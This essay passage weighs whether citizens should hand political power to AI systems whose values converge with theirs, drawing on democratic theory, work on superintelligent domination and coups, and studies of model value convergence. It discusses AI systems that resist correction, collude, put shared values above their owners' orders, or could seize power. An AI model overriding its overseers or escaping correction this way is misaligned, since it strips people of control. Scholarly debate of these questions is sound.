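A reader commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter saw a conflict between demanding alignment and demanding moral discovery. If human values are mistaken, why would a system aligned with them ever adopt better ones? Developers could avoid this problem by training a system to look for moral truth rather than to hold particular opinions. But people could then no longer confirm that the system was aligned by checking that it agreed with them, because a system that had discovered something important about ethics and one that had gone wrong would both reach surprising conclusions.

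### What a handoff would look like

Bentham's Bulldog calls representative democracy a kind of handoff, since voters already let other people decide for them. The comparison leaves out that voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, and only some of his proposals keep that power. In the podcast that Forethought summarises, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed electing AI representatives ("President Claude"), giving political rights to digital minds, and a gradual drift in which people lose control without deciding to give it up. In the essay, he suggests a bargain in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

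Bentham's Bulldog particularly likes political rights for digital minds. If there were enough of them, they would outvote people, and he thinks refusing them the vote would disenfranchise far more beings than handoff would. His argument assumes that digital minds would be numerous and would matter morally. Letting them vote would also create an obvious opportunity for fraud. One reader objected that powerful companies and states would produce digital minds in bulk to vote for their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that a system under a corporation's influence presumably would not be virtuous. The reader replied that an owner could make a system virtuous to encourage people to hand power over to it, and then seize control.

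In his essay, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments guard against such capture by requiring the leading models of rival companies to agree on a plan before anyone carries it out, with independent investigators checking for collusion. He expects this to work because the models "don't have the same set of values". If AI systems came to share the same values, a plan that satisfied one would satisfy them all, so their agreement would give people very little protection.

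People could stay in charge and take advice from AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He adds that people would ignore the advice where they most needed it, because the moral errors that survive are the ones people least want to correct. But the chess comparison works because anyone can see who won the game. When an AI system makes a moral recommendation that nearly everyone finds repellent, people cannot easily tell whether it has noticed something they missed or made a mistake, so a veto is much more useful than it would be in chess.

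If handoff happens early, he wants a legal procedure, like a constitutional convention, through which people could resume control. The podcast also covered the opposite option, in which we would "tie ourselves to the mast" and make the transfer permanent. Some fear that handoff would be irreversible, and he replies that leaving people in charge can be irreversible too, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. But a country that keeps power can still hand it over later, while one that has given it up would need the system's cooperation to get it back. The legal procedure would therefore depend on the system still behaving well, even though people would most want to use it if the system were behaving badly.

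### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that knowing the best decision does not give someone the right to impose it. He calls the contrary assumption the expert/boss fallacy, and answers it with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On this view, knowing the best tax rate would not give an AI system the right to impose it. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

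Arneson agrees that expertise confers no right to rule, because he thinks only results do. He would still put the expert in charge if that turned out best. Estlund would not, and a religious example shows why. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know God's will, but everyone else mistakenly doubts that they know it. Estlund thinks it would be wrong to coerce the doubters based on doctrines they reasonably do not accept, even though the doctrines are true.

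Estlund therefore requires that the justification for political authority be acceptable to all qualified points of view. The view that one's own race should rule the others does not qualify, so a person who holds it cannot block a justification by objecting to it. But a view can be false and still qualify. Estlund suspects that any proposal to give power to the wise would fail this test, because people would have qualified objections to whatever ranking of citizens it relied on.

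Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could settle its laws by tossing a coin, which gives everyone equal influence over the outcome because nobody has any. People want more than that from a procedure. Estlund compares democracy to trial by jury. Juries make mistakes, but they do much better than chance, which is part of why a jailer should not free a prisoner he privately believes is innocent. Similarly, Estlund thinks he would have to pay a somewhat unjust tax if a properly working democracy had imposed it after hearing his objections.

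### Would shared values satisfy Estlund?

Even if every citizen had the same values as the AI system, Estlund's requirement that no qualified point of view object might not be met. The objection he describes is about who knows best, and people who agree on values can disagree about that. Two voters who care equally about pensioners and poor families may have different opinions of the system's forecasts, or of the company that trains it. Either could reasonably refuse to accept the system as an authority.

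Citizens would have less to object to if they also came to trust the system. Rule by AI would not involve ranking any citizen as wiser than another, so it would avoid the comparison that Estlund expects people to resent. He calls his claim that no undemocratic arrangement could pass the test a conjecture, and this case might refute it. I think that would be an uncomfortable result for his theory if citizens trusted the system only because it had told them to. Estlund accepts that consent given under threat does not count, and he would need a similar rule for acceptance produced by the ruler.

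Even sincere trust in the system would settle the question of its authority only while that trust lasted. One citizen with a qualified doubt would reopen the question, so the system's authority would depend on citizens remaining free to develop doubts and express them.

### The gap that theory leaves

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask who should choose the values that developers build into AI systems. Experts could work them out from moral theory, or the people affected could decide. If we were certain what was right, they argue, we could justify the choice by showing that it was correct. But reasonable people disagree about morality, including whether moral questions have correct answers, whether the answers are the same for everyone, and how to find them, so we ought to be uncertain about what is right. Moral theory alone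 therefore cannot justify imposing one set of values, which leaves what they call a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill this gap with a political justification, by giving everyone affected a say.

Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy its owner meat. Nobody has coerced her if she can use a different assistant or walk to the butcher, but if that assistant is the only practical way to shop, whoever chose its values is forcing them on her.

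Steingrüber and Baum doubt that a vote would solve this problem. A democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should count equally, which a vote cannot itself justify. People who disagree deeply may also agree on so little that developers have to add values nobody voted for, which brings back the coercion. Experts may be able to supply the missing values another way, by weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and choosing the option that does best overall. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that are "too uniformly aligned".

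With shared values, people would agree on much more, so developers would have less to add. But if every assistant refused to buy meat, the few people who still wanted it would have no other assistant to use. The gap might also seem to close, since disagreement was what made people uncertain. Whether they would be entitled to more confidence depends on why the disagreement ended. If it ended because everyone had listened to the same advisers, they would have learned little about morality from their agreement.

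In *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, Umbrello (2026) explains Pope Leo XIV's argument in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that aligning AI with privately chosen values is insufficient, however well a company does it. The Pope's reason is that the public had no part in choosing those values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, stress the opposite danger, that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. The two claims are compatible, because the Pope's concerns legitimacy and Kazeev and Phan's concerns the quality of the values. But someone who values democracy only for its results can give weight to the Pope's objection only if leaving the public out leads to worse ones.

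### If the systems agree but nobody can check

I find the fifth premise, that people could recognise a better decision-maker, the hardest to accept. Arneson raises this problem against proposals to give educated voters more power. An exam can show who understands economics or reasons well about strategy, but a clever person with terrible aims would pass it. The ability to recognise justice matters more, and he says we "do not have a clue" how to test for that neutrally. The alternative is to give power to whoever holds the view of justice that now seems best supported. Arneson calls this the Bolshevik strategy and notes its horrible record, though he does not think every version of it would have to be illiberal. Citizens who already shared an AI system's values would be judging it by those same values, so it would pass this second kind of test easily and they would learn nothing from the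 result.

Bentham's Bulldog would ask the systems themselves, once people had some assurance that the systems were good at philosophy. Moorhouse was sceptical that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophy well enough. Another idea from the podcast was to train systems to reason by different rules and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement between systems that could easily have disagreed would be much better evidence than agreement between systems that had learned from the same texts in the same way.

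Nobody can check whether voters are right about justice either, so an instrumentalist cannot reply that democracy wins by default. She has to compare two decision-makers whose quality is uncertain. It would help her to separate the parts of a decision that people can check from the parts they cannot. Kazeev and Phan make a similar distinction. They want developers to train AI for accuracy and competence, which people can measure against facts and outcomes, and they accept that in some conflicts, such as growth against conservation, no outside standard shows either side to be right. In the tax case, a system could build up a record of forecasting prices and pension deficits. If that record were excellent, an instrumentalist might reasonably let the system set the rate within limits, though the record would not show whether the system was right about what the young owe the old.

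On that question she should give some weight to the systems' agreement, depending on how independently they reached it, and prefer an arrangement that lets people undo a mistake. Elections let them do that, so she has a reason to keep elections even if she suspects that the systems are wiser than the voters. This reason is weaker if the voters learned their standards from the same systems, since they might mistake a bad policy for a success. Waiting also does harm, which would be enormous if Bentham's Bulldog is right about what is at stake. If somebody devised a trustworthy test of moral judgment and an AI system passed it, she would have to decide whether the good that voting does for the voters justified accepting worse decisions.

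## Third view: democracy is about who holds power, whatever people want

The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2014) denies in *Rule Over None II* that democracy is valuable because it gives people what they want. If he is right, citizens who all wanted the same tax rate and got it could still lack what makes democracy valuable. An instrumentalist who weighs the benefits of voting against the quality of decisions would also leave out the main consideration, which is who has power over whom.

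Philosophers who hold this view have argued that citizens are equals, that nobody should live at another's mercy, and that free people obey only laws they have made. All of them would condemn a human dictator, but some would not condemn rule by a machine.

### Equal standing

Thomas Christiano argues that citizens need to be able to see that they count equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument roughly as follows:

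1. A society should advance everyone's interests equally, or at least give everyone an equal chance to advance them.
2. People have a poor and biased understanding of interests, both their own and other people's.
3. Everyone has a basic interest in being able to see that society treats her as an equal. A ruler's word is not enough, because rulers are biased too.
4. When people disagree about how to shape the society they share, and their interests conflict, only an equal say for each of them treats everyone as an equal in a way they can all see.

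The argument also limits what voters may do. A majority can't vote to take away a minority's right to vote, since that would openly deny that the minority are equals.

The pensioner and the low-paid worker would each have reason to doubt the other's idea of a fair tax, because their interests conflict even if their values don't. But the fourth step assumes that people disagree, so it would be much weaker if they ranked every policy the same way.

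Kolodny's argument for democracy does not depend on people disagreeing. He starts from the complaint people have against ranking below another person, as a slave ranks below a master. Political decisions direct the use of force, and he calls the power to use force "the power that usually determines the distribution of other powers". Someone with more say than her neighbours over the police and the army therefore stands above them, however she uses it. Even a king who wanted exactly what his subjects wanted would be their superior. Kolodny concludes that citizens can be social equals only if they have equal political power, which only democratic institutions give them.

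### Non-domination

In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) places himself in a republican tradition that goes back to Rome and centres on the free person, the *liber*, whom nobody dominates. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) quotes the definition of domination from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. One person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A horse whose rider lets it wander is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

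Every state interferes with its citizens by taxing them and imprisoning some of them. Pettit thinks a state can do this without dominating its citizens if they can effectively contest its decisions. He therefore thinks they need democracy even when the state happens to want what they want, because it still has the power to override them. He also offers an informal check, the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

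### Making the law together

Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked in *The Social Contract* (1762) how people could live under common laws and remain as free as before. He answered that they must make the laws themselves, because someone who obeys her own law is following her own will. He thought nobody could will something on another person's behalf, so he wanted citizens to vote on laws directly rather than through representatives.

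But someone who votes against a law and loses still has to obey it. Rousseau replied that she must have been mistaken about the general will, meaning what the citizens will for their common good. In 1970 the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that if people govern themselves only when they freely choose the decisions that bind them, the losers are not governing themselves. He therefore thought that only a direct democracy with unanimous votes could leave everyone free. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the obvious objection that people rarely agree on major political issues.

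That objection would be weaker if citizens' values converged. People who ranked policies alike could pass laws unanimously, which would make Wolff's ideal practical for the first time. In his view, agreement would make democracy more legitimate, but citizens would still have to vote, because agreeing on a policy does not make it law.

Kolodny denies that democracy's value lies in self-government of this kind. A single voter among fifty million has almost no effect on the law, so she can hardly be called its author. Others say the author is the community as a whole. Some of them add that a community could use its right of self-determination to set up undemocratic institutions. On their view, citizens could vote unanimously to let an AI system govern.

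### A government nobody can stop

Suppose that in the country with the consumption tax, all citizens want the same things, and the system knows what each of them wants and always does it. When everyone favours the tax cut, it cuts the tax that afternoon. If everyone came to regret the cut, it would restore the old rate. It also runs the police, the pension fund and the power grid, and nobody, including the company that built it, could stop it.

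Christiano would ask how the citizens know that the system treats them as equals. As long as the citizens all want the same things, a system that gave weight only to pensioners' wishes would behave exactly like one that gave weight to everybody's. The difference would appear once the citizens wanted different things, and by then they could do nothing about it.

Kolodny may have no objection to rule by an AI system. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* he argues that only natural persons can stand in relations of inferiority. He thinks it is a category mistake to ask what it would mean to be the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble. If an AI system belongs in the same category as states and companies, no one can be its inferior. This supports Lechterman's suspicion that obeying the algocrat would place no citizen below another as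 long as no person controlled it. But the citizens' equality would come from their all being equally powerless.

Pettit's theory condemns the arrangement more clearly. He agrees with Kolodny that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, but that leaves open whether an AI system could dominate them. Sparrow applies the theory to a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability at almost everything and wishes us well. He thinks we would be its pets, and "the pets of kind owners are still pets". It might ask what we want before it acts, but a government has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens can check it, and ultimately overthrow it, when its reasons fail to convince them. Sparrow thinks the system would have to be unable to harm us, not just unwilling, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.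 A fixed limit could also go wrong if the system's idea of our interests came to differ from ours.

Rousseau and Wolff would say that the citizens no longer make their own laws. They agreed once to let the system govern, and their children never agreed to it. Each new law since then has matched the citizens' will without coming from it.

An instrumentalist would ask all these critics to name one person who is worse off. Arneson argues that only the interests or rights of the people under a power can justify it, and here everybody gets what they asked for. She might say that people distrust unstoppable rulers because of how human ones have behaved, but in this example the ruler is guaranteed to behave well. If powerlessness made the citizens miserable, she would count the misery as a bad result, but they could be content.

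She should be less happy about a government that does whatever people want, since everyone might want something terrible. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI system that could never act against human interests would allow the attacks, while a friendly system without that limit would intervene. Luck thinks the second system is better even though it dominates us. He also points out that Sparrow's argument seems to give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Luck suggests we should want as much freedom as we can have while something good can still intervene when that is right.

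Luck's example counts against the government in the tax country, which would carry out the attack on request. But it is weaker as a defence of domination, because preventing mass killing is about the easiest kind of interference to justify, and most of what governments do is nothing like it. Luck also mentions parents, who dominate their children for good reasons, though he grants that adults are not vulnerable in the same way.

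Republicans can better answer the instrumentalist by pointing out that the guarantee exists only in the example. Nobody living in the country could know that the system would always do what they wanted, and a thousand good decisions would not prove that the next one would be good. A cautious instrumentalist could agree with all of this. The two sides disagree about a ruler whose good behaviour is certain. Many people feel that a slave with a perfectly kind owner is still wronged, and an instrumentalist will reply that these people have failed to imagine that the owner's kindness is certain. Thought experiments are unlikely to settle that disagreement. In practice both sides would want a way to stop the system, but the republican would accept worse decisions to get one.

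### Where language models could help

Developers have already tried out language models in smaller parts of the democratic process. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviewed projects from roughly the first year after GPT-4's release in 2023. In these projects, models summarised public comments, ran discussions, combined people's opinions into statements that would attract wider support, or predicted how individuals would vote so that a model could stand in for them.

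Lazar and Manuali judged these uses by six democratic values:

- Equality: everyone has the same standing in the final decision.
- Authorisation: citizens control the people who act in their name and can hold them to account.
- Participation: taking part in politics is itself a good.
- Conciliation: people with competing interests find compromises, and losers have a reason to accept defeat.
- Transformation: citizens change their views by dealing with one another.
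- Collective intelligence: decisions draw on what many people know.

Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should stay "well clear" of formal decisions. A procedure for settling competing claims has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and a majority vote with some constitutional protections meets that standard. When a model writes the winning statement, nobody can trace how the model derived it from the citizens' opinions, and running the model again might produce a different result. If the stakes were high, people would also try to manipulate the process. In one project, 84% of participants said that the statement a model assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali point to the other 16%, and suspect that people would be harder to satisfy if the decision mattered more to them.

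They would object to models that vote on people's behalf even if the models were accurate. The projects treated each person's opinions as fixed and never required her to meet someone who disagreed and perhaps give ground. She also could not develop civic virtue by handing her politics to a machine. They are more open to using models to summarize comments, but models tend to miss rare and important ones, so the record could leave out the few people whom a policy would seriously harm.

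Lazar and Manuali are much more open to using models in what they call the informal public sphere, where citizens talk, look for information and hold leaders to account. There, models could moderate discussions, reorder social media feeds, simplify official language and argue people out of conspiracy theories. Even the deliberation projects could be useful, provided they do not claim to settle anything. With clear standards for a good summary, models might also help governments read public comments. The AI advisers in the tax vote are an acceptable use on this view. But the advisers might affect the result more than many of the formal uses would, because they would answer "how should I vote?" for millions of people.

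Some of these reasons would weaken if citizens shared the same values. Fewer people would need to be reconciled to losing a vote, and people who already agreed would gain less from persuading one another. They would still need control over whoever acted in their name, and participation would still be valuable if it is valuable now. Models have also improved since the review, so the complaints about accuracy may be out of date, but a more capable model is not necessarily easier to inspect.

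### Six tests for rule by a superintelligence

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence could govern acceptably even with a narrow mandate, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. In his example, the system tries to do its job, and people can suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost applies six tests, and the last column of the table gives his view of what might fix each problem.

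| Test | What it asks | Problem with a superintelligence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | They cannot follow the reasons | New theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it explain itself and penalise it? | All three become harder at once | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody knows how to guarantee this | Technical progress |
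| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | It could interfere at will | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Its mandate keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost counts the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, which means they would persist however engineers built the system. Subsidiarity fails partly because legislatures would see the system succeed and freely give it more to do. Each transfer would be democratic, but the legislatures would lose most of their power. Rost thinks better institutions might solve the problems of subsidiarity and resilience, since courts could enforce limits on the system's mandate and several systems could replace the single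 one.

He argues that the other two structural failures are deeper because political theorists have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators can oversee a central bank because, with economists' help, they can tell whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the bank is secretive, the other checks still work. Every check on a superintelligence depends on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves, so the checks fail together.

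Rawls's idea of public reason requires that citizens be able to assess the justifications for political power. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. The reasoning of sentencing software used in American courts was hidden because its developer claimed it as a trade secret. Better tools or disclosure rules could solve that problem, but they could not solve the problem of reasoning beyond human understanding. Non-domination raises a similar difficulty. The usual republican response to an institution that is too powerful is to narrow its mandate or replace its officials. But if an AI system's power comes from being more capable than people, Rost thinks neither would help, and it is unclear what contesting its decisions would mean.

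He may be too quick to assume that people could not assess a superintelligence's reasons. People can often check an answer they could never have found, as mathematicians do with a difficult proof. A system might discover a better pension scheme by a method people couldn't understand, then explain the scheme's advantages in terms voters could follow. Voters would still have to consider whether the system had left something out.

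Critics could also say that because Rost took his tests from democratic theory, a ruler unlike any human was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get varied results. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, while sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a superintelligence. Rost's better reply is that he makes the theories' commitments explicit and asks, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the proposal or with the theory.

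An instrumentalist doesn't share those commitments, but Rost makes it even harder for her to explain how people would recognise a better decision-maker. An AI system may understand better than anyone whether the measures of its success capture what people care about, so people would need its help to judge how well it decides.

Rost also suggests that several superintelligences with different objectives could check one another. If AI systems shared the same values, this remedy would be weaker, as would Bentham's Bulldog's plan to make rival models agree. The systems might still catch one another's mistakes in a pension forecast.

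### If rulers no longer need people

Equal votes give people little power if nobody has to respect the result. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* that liberal democracy has survived because power is dispersed widely enough to stop any one person from doing too much damage. He thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end this dispersal of power even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Suppose a US defence research agency built an ASI and the head of the project decided to seize power. The system could defeat any army the president sent, and the agency could refuse an order from Congress to hand the system over. Democracy would then continue only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

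*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower route to a similar result, without a coup. States have had to take some notice of their citizens because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. If AI systems supply these instead, governments have less reason to listen, even if elections continue as usual.

Dickens sees two ways liberal democracy could survive. In one, AI improves slowly, many people control it at every stage, and no new generation of systems can overpower all the copies of the previous one. In the other, a superintelligence protects liberal democracy and refuses orders to violate people's liberties. It would also have to refuse orders to stop protecting them, so its designers could not correct a mistake. Sparrow would presumably object that people living under this system would still be its pets, even if they kept holding elections.

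Some of Dickens's readers thought he had moved too fast from what a project could do to what it would do. One pointed out that the United States remained a democracy after it built the atomic bomb, and that Oppenheimer did not take over. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a bomb cannot run a tax office or police a city. Anyone who wanted to rule with it still needed thousands of people to cooperate. Another reader doubted that one system would dominate, and suggested that several might keep one another in check. Dickens's conclusion is strongest if one project gets far ahead, and he admits that he is describing a default outcome that people might avoid.

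### Would diverse values still matter?

If democracy depends on dispersed power, it may not matter much whether citizens share the same values. Whether they agreed about everything or nothing, they could keep their democracy as long as each group retained some power, and would lose it if one group controlled a superintelligence. Madison expected rival interests to hold one another back in a large republic, but they can do that only if each has something the others need.

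The best counter-argument is that different values help to keep power dispersed. A general who wants to overthrow the government needs soldiers to obey him, officials to process his orders and engineers to keep the electricity running. Some will refuse because they want something else. If AI systems did all these jobs and had the same values, an argument that persuaded one to join the coup would probably persuade the rest. Even a country where ten thousand people each owned a system could have a single centre of power, if the systems put their shared values above their owners' orders. If each system simply obeyed its owner, it would matter whether the owners had different values, not whether the systems did.

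Shared values could also protect democracy. Systems that all refused to help with a coup would be safer than a mixture in which half would join. Citizens, too, need some agreement about what counts as seizing power before they can resist it together. But this protection would depend on how good the shared values were. In a mixture of systems, if a mistake were made in training one, others might still refuse.

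## Are AI systems converging on the same values?

Leading AI models tend to give similar answers to many broad moral and political questions, and more capable models seem to agree more closely than weaker ones. But models from different companies, and sometimes from the same company, still give opposite answers when two widely accepted values conflict. The tax vote involves such a conflict, between pensioners' security and relief for poor families, so advisers with a similar general outlook could still recommend different votes.

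Studies in this area examine how models answer survey questions, how they choose between outcomes or act in dilemmas, or how similar their writing is when they are asked for a metaphor or an idea. A model's survey answers can give all lives equal weight while its choices still favour some lives, and two models can write alike without favouring the same outcomes. Most studies also look at models at a single point in time, so they can show that models are similar but not that they are becoming more similar.

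### Choices between outcomes

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models, and each model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which event it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first, and recorded how often it chose each event.

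They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would explain each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of an event varies at random around an average, which gives this probability that a model prefers event x to event y:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ is an event's average utility, σ² is how much its utility varies, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. If x and y have the same average utility, the probability of preferring x is one half, and it approaches one as x's average rises above y's. If a model's choices followed no consistent ranking, no set of utilities would fit them well. Utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, doing so in under 1% of the cases sampled.

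Mazeika and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between two models' utilities for the same events. The result is 1 if the two sets of utilities are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The higher the models scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the more similar their utilities were, and this held across different model families.

Two models' utilities can have a high cosine similarity even if the models disagree about every controversial event. Suppose two models judge ten events. They agree on eight that hardly anyone would dispute, giving each a utility of 2 or −2. The other two events are controversial, and one model gives them 1 and −1 while the other gives them −1 and 1. The cosine similarity is still 30/34, or about 0.88.

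Some of the apparent convergence may also come from stronger models being more consistent. A weak model that often answers at random will have noisy utilities, so it will look different from every other model even if its underlying leanings are the same. The study also compared weaker models with stronger ones, rather than models from successive years, and its largest models are now several generations old.

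The method reveals leanings that a direct question would miss. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny this preference if asked. They also tested whether a model's utilities predict its answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

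The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model chooses between pairs of well-known people, companies or countries, and the Center turns the choices into a ranking. For example, a model chooses which of two countries it trusts more to be a force for good. These preferences depend on what the model has learned about each country as well as on the model's values.

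### Political leanings

Mazeika and colleagues also measured each model's utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had a language model imitate more than 30 politicians and party averages. They then reduced the 150 utilities to the two dimensions on which the models and politicians differed most. The main dimension ran from left to right, and most of the models sat close together towards the left. But plotting models alongside politicians from both parties will make almost any group of models look tightly packed, and the plot leaves out disagreements that do not follow party lines.

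*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models with role-play. In each of 20 scenarios, a model faced a local political dispute that became more pressing over four stages, until it had to say what it had sacrificed and why. Three language models, including two of those tested (Claude and Grok), then scored the answers for five liberal and five conservative traits. The paper combined these into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

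Khetan and Khetan report that seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. They give three different overall scores for the eighth, Grok: −22.7, −17.84 and −7.81, the last of which does not differ significantly from zero. Gemini's score is 28 in one table and 14 in another. The judges gave 15.5 to a test answer that the researchers had written to be balanced, so a model scoring 19 was only slightly to the left of what these judges treated as neutral.

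Models with nearly the same score often took different sides on particular policies:

| Model | Overall score | $25 minimum wage | Halfway house nearby | Carbon tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39 | Mixed | Conditional support | Moved towards support |
| DeepSeek | 37 | Conditional support | Conditional support | Oppose |
| GPT | 29 | Support | Support | Support |
| Gemini | 28 | Mixed or oppose | Conditional support | Mixed |
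| Qwen (further trained) | 26 | Conditional support | Conditional support | Conditional support |
| Qwen (base) | 26 | Oppose | Mixed | Conditional support |
| Claude | 25 | Oppose | Oppose | Conditional support |
| Grok | −8 | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

GPT and Claude are four points apart, yet GPT supported the minimum wage and the halfway house while Claude opposed both. All eight models agreed on free speech and would have let speakers with extreme views give a talk. A model's general leaning is therefore a poor guide to how it would advise someone to vote on a particular law. Khetan and Khetan also acknowledge that a model may be role-playing and expressing the values of its character.

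### When values conflict

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where language models disagree. Starting from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, they generated more than 300,000 requests that put two of these values in conflict. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than rich cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed the need to make a profit.

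Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000 some models favoured a value that others opposed. The larger number is less striking than it seems, because a request counted if any one of the 66 possible pairs of models differed. The smaller number is stronger evidence of disagreement, though both come from requests that the researchers designed to be difficult.

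Some of the differences depended on which company made the model. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models to efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok to emotional connection. But every model refused more often than usual when requests might lead to child grooming. The researchers drew the values they studied from Claude's conversations and mostly used Claude models as judges, so they may have measured differences in the values Claude emphasizes better than other differences.

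The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports similar contrasts in a smaller test, Philosophy Bench (2026). Benedict Brady gave models 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales manager demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would have broken a moral duty, and it differed most from other models in refusing to lie. Grok 4.2 did almost anything users asked. GPT models mostly followed the user's preferences and avoided moral language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach most readily when instructed to reason in a particular way.

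These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding. Models can have similar utilities over a broad list of events because they agree that poverty, war and dishonesty are bad. They can still disagree about which of two good things to give up, as Berlin would have expected people to do.

### What surveys can show

In June 2026 The Economist published the results of giving 25 models the World Values Survey, the international poll mentioned earlier. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) describes the results as a map with two axes. One runs from traditional religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with survival and basic needs to concern with self-expression. Most models were on the self-expression side, far from the populations of most countries.

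The models were also far from one another, and neither the company that made a model nor its country explained the model's position. OpenAI's GPT-4o was almost in the same place as R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but R1 and DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the religious–secular axis. Grok stood apart as a more traditional model.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more agreement among models. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores for ten basic values, such as achievement, tradition and self-direction. They then scored about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same values. Most models differed more from the country they most resembled than any two countries differed from each other. The researchers conclude that advanced models share a "highly concentrated, idealized value core".

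They also found that about half of a representative group of 21 models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. This comparison set one model's repeated answers against the answers of many different people, which makes the result less surprising. It doesn't measure agreement between models, and the core was not perfectly uniform in that respect. Of five human types the researchers identified, GPT-4.1 matched one with a strong taste for novelty, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched one that cares about power and hardly at all about novelty.

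The language of a question also affects how AI systems answer it. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in two written forms of Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. If an AI system's values are what it consistently favours regardless of wording, a leaning that disappears when the question is translated is not one of its values. But every AI adviser in a country with one language could still share that leaning.

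Small technical decisions can also change the result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from the same survey and measured how far their answers were from those of people in several countries. Americans and Britons differed by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. A model from the French company Mistral differed from Americans by 0.022, much as another Western country might, when it explained its reasoning and Libovický sampled its answers at random. When the same model always produced its most likely next word instead, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times the difference between Germans and Iranians.

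Libovický also points out that people's opinions tend to go together. For example, someone who wants religion to play a stronger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The method that brought Mistral's average answers closest to those of Americans made its opinions correlate in a way not seen among people in any country he studied, so a model can match a population's average answers without sharing its outlook.

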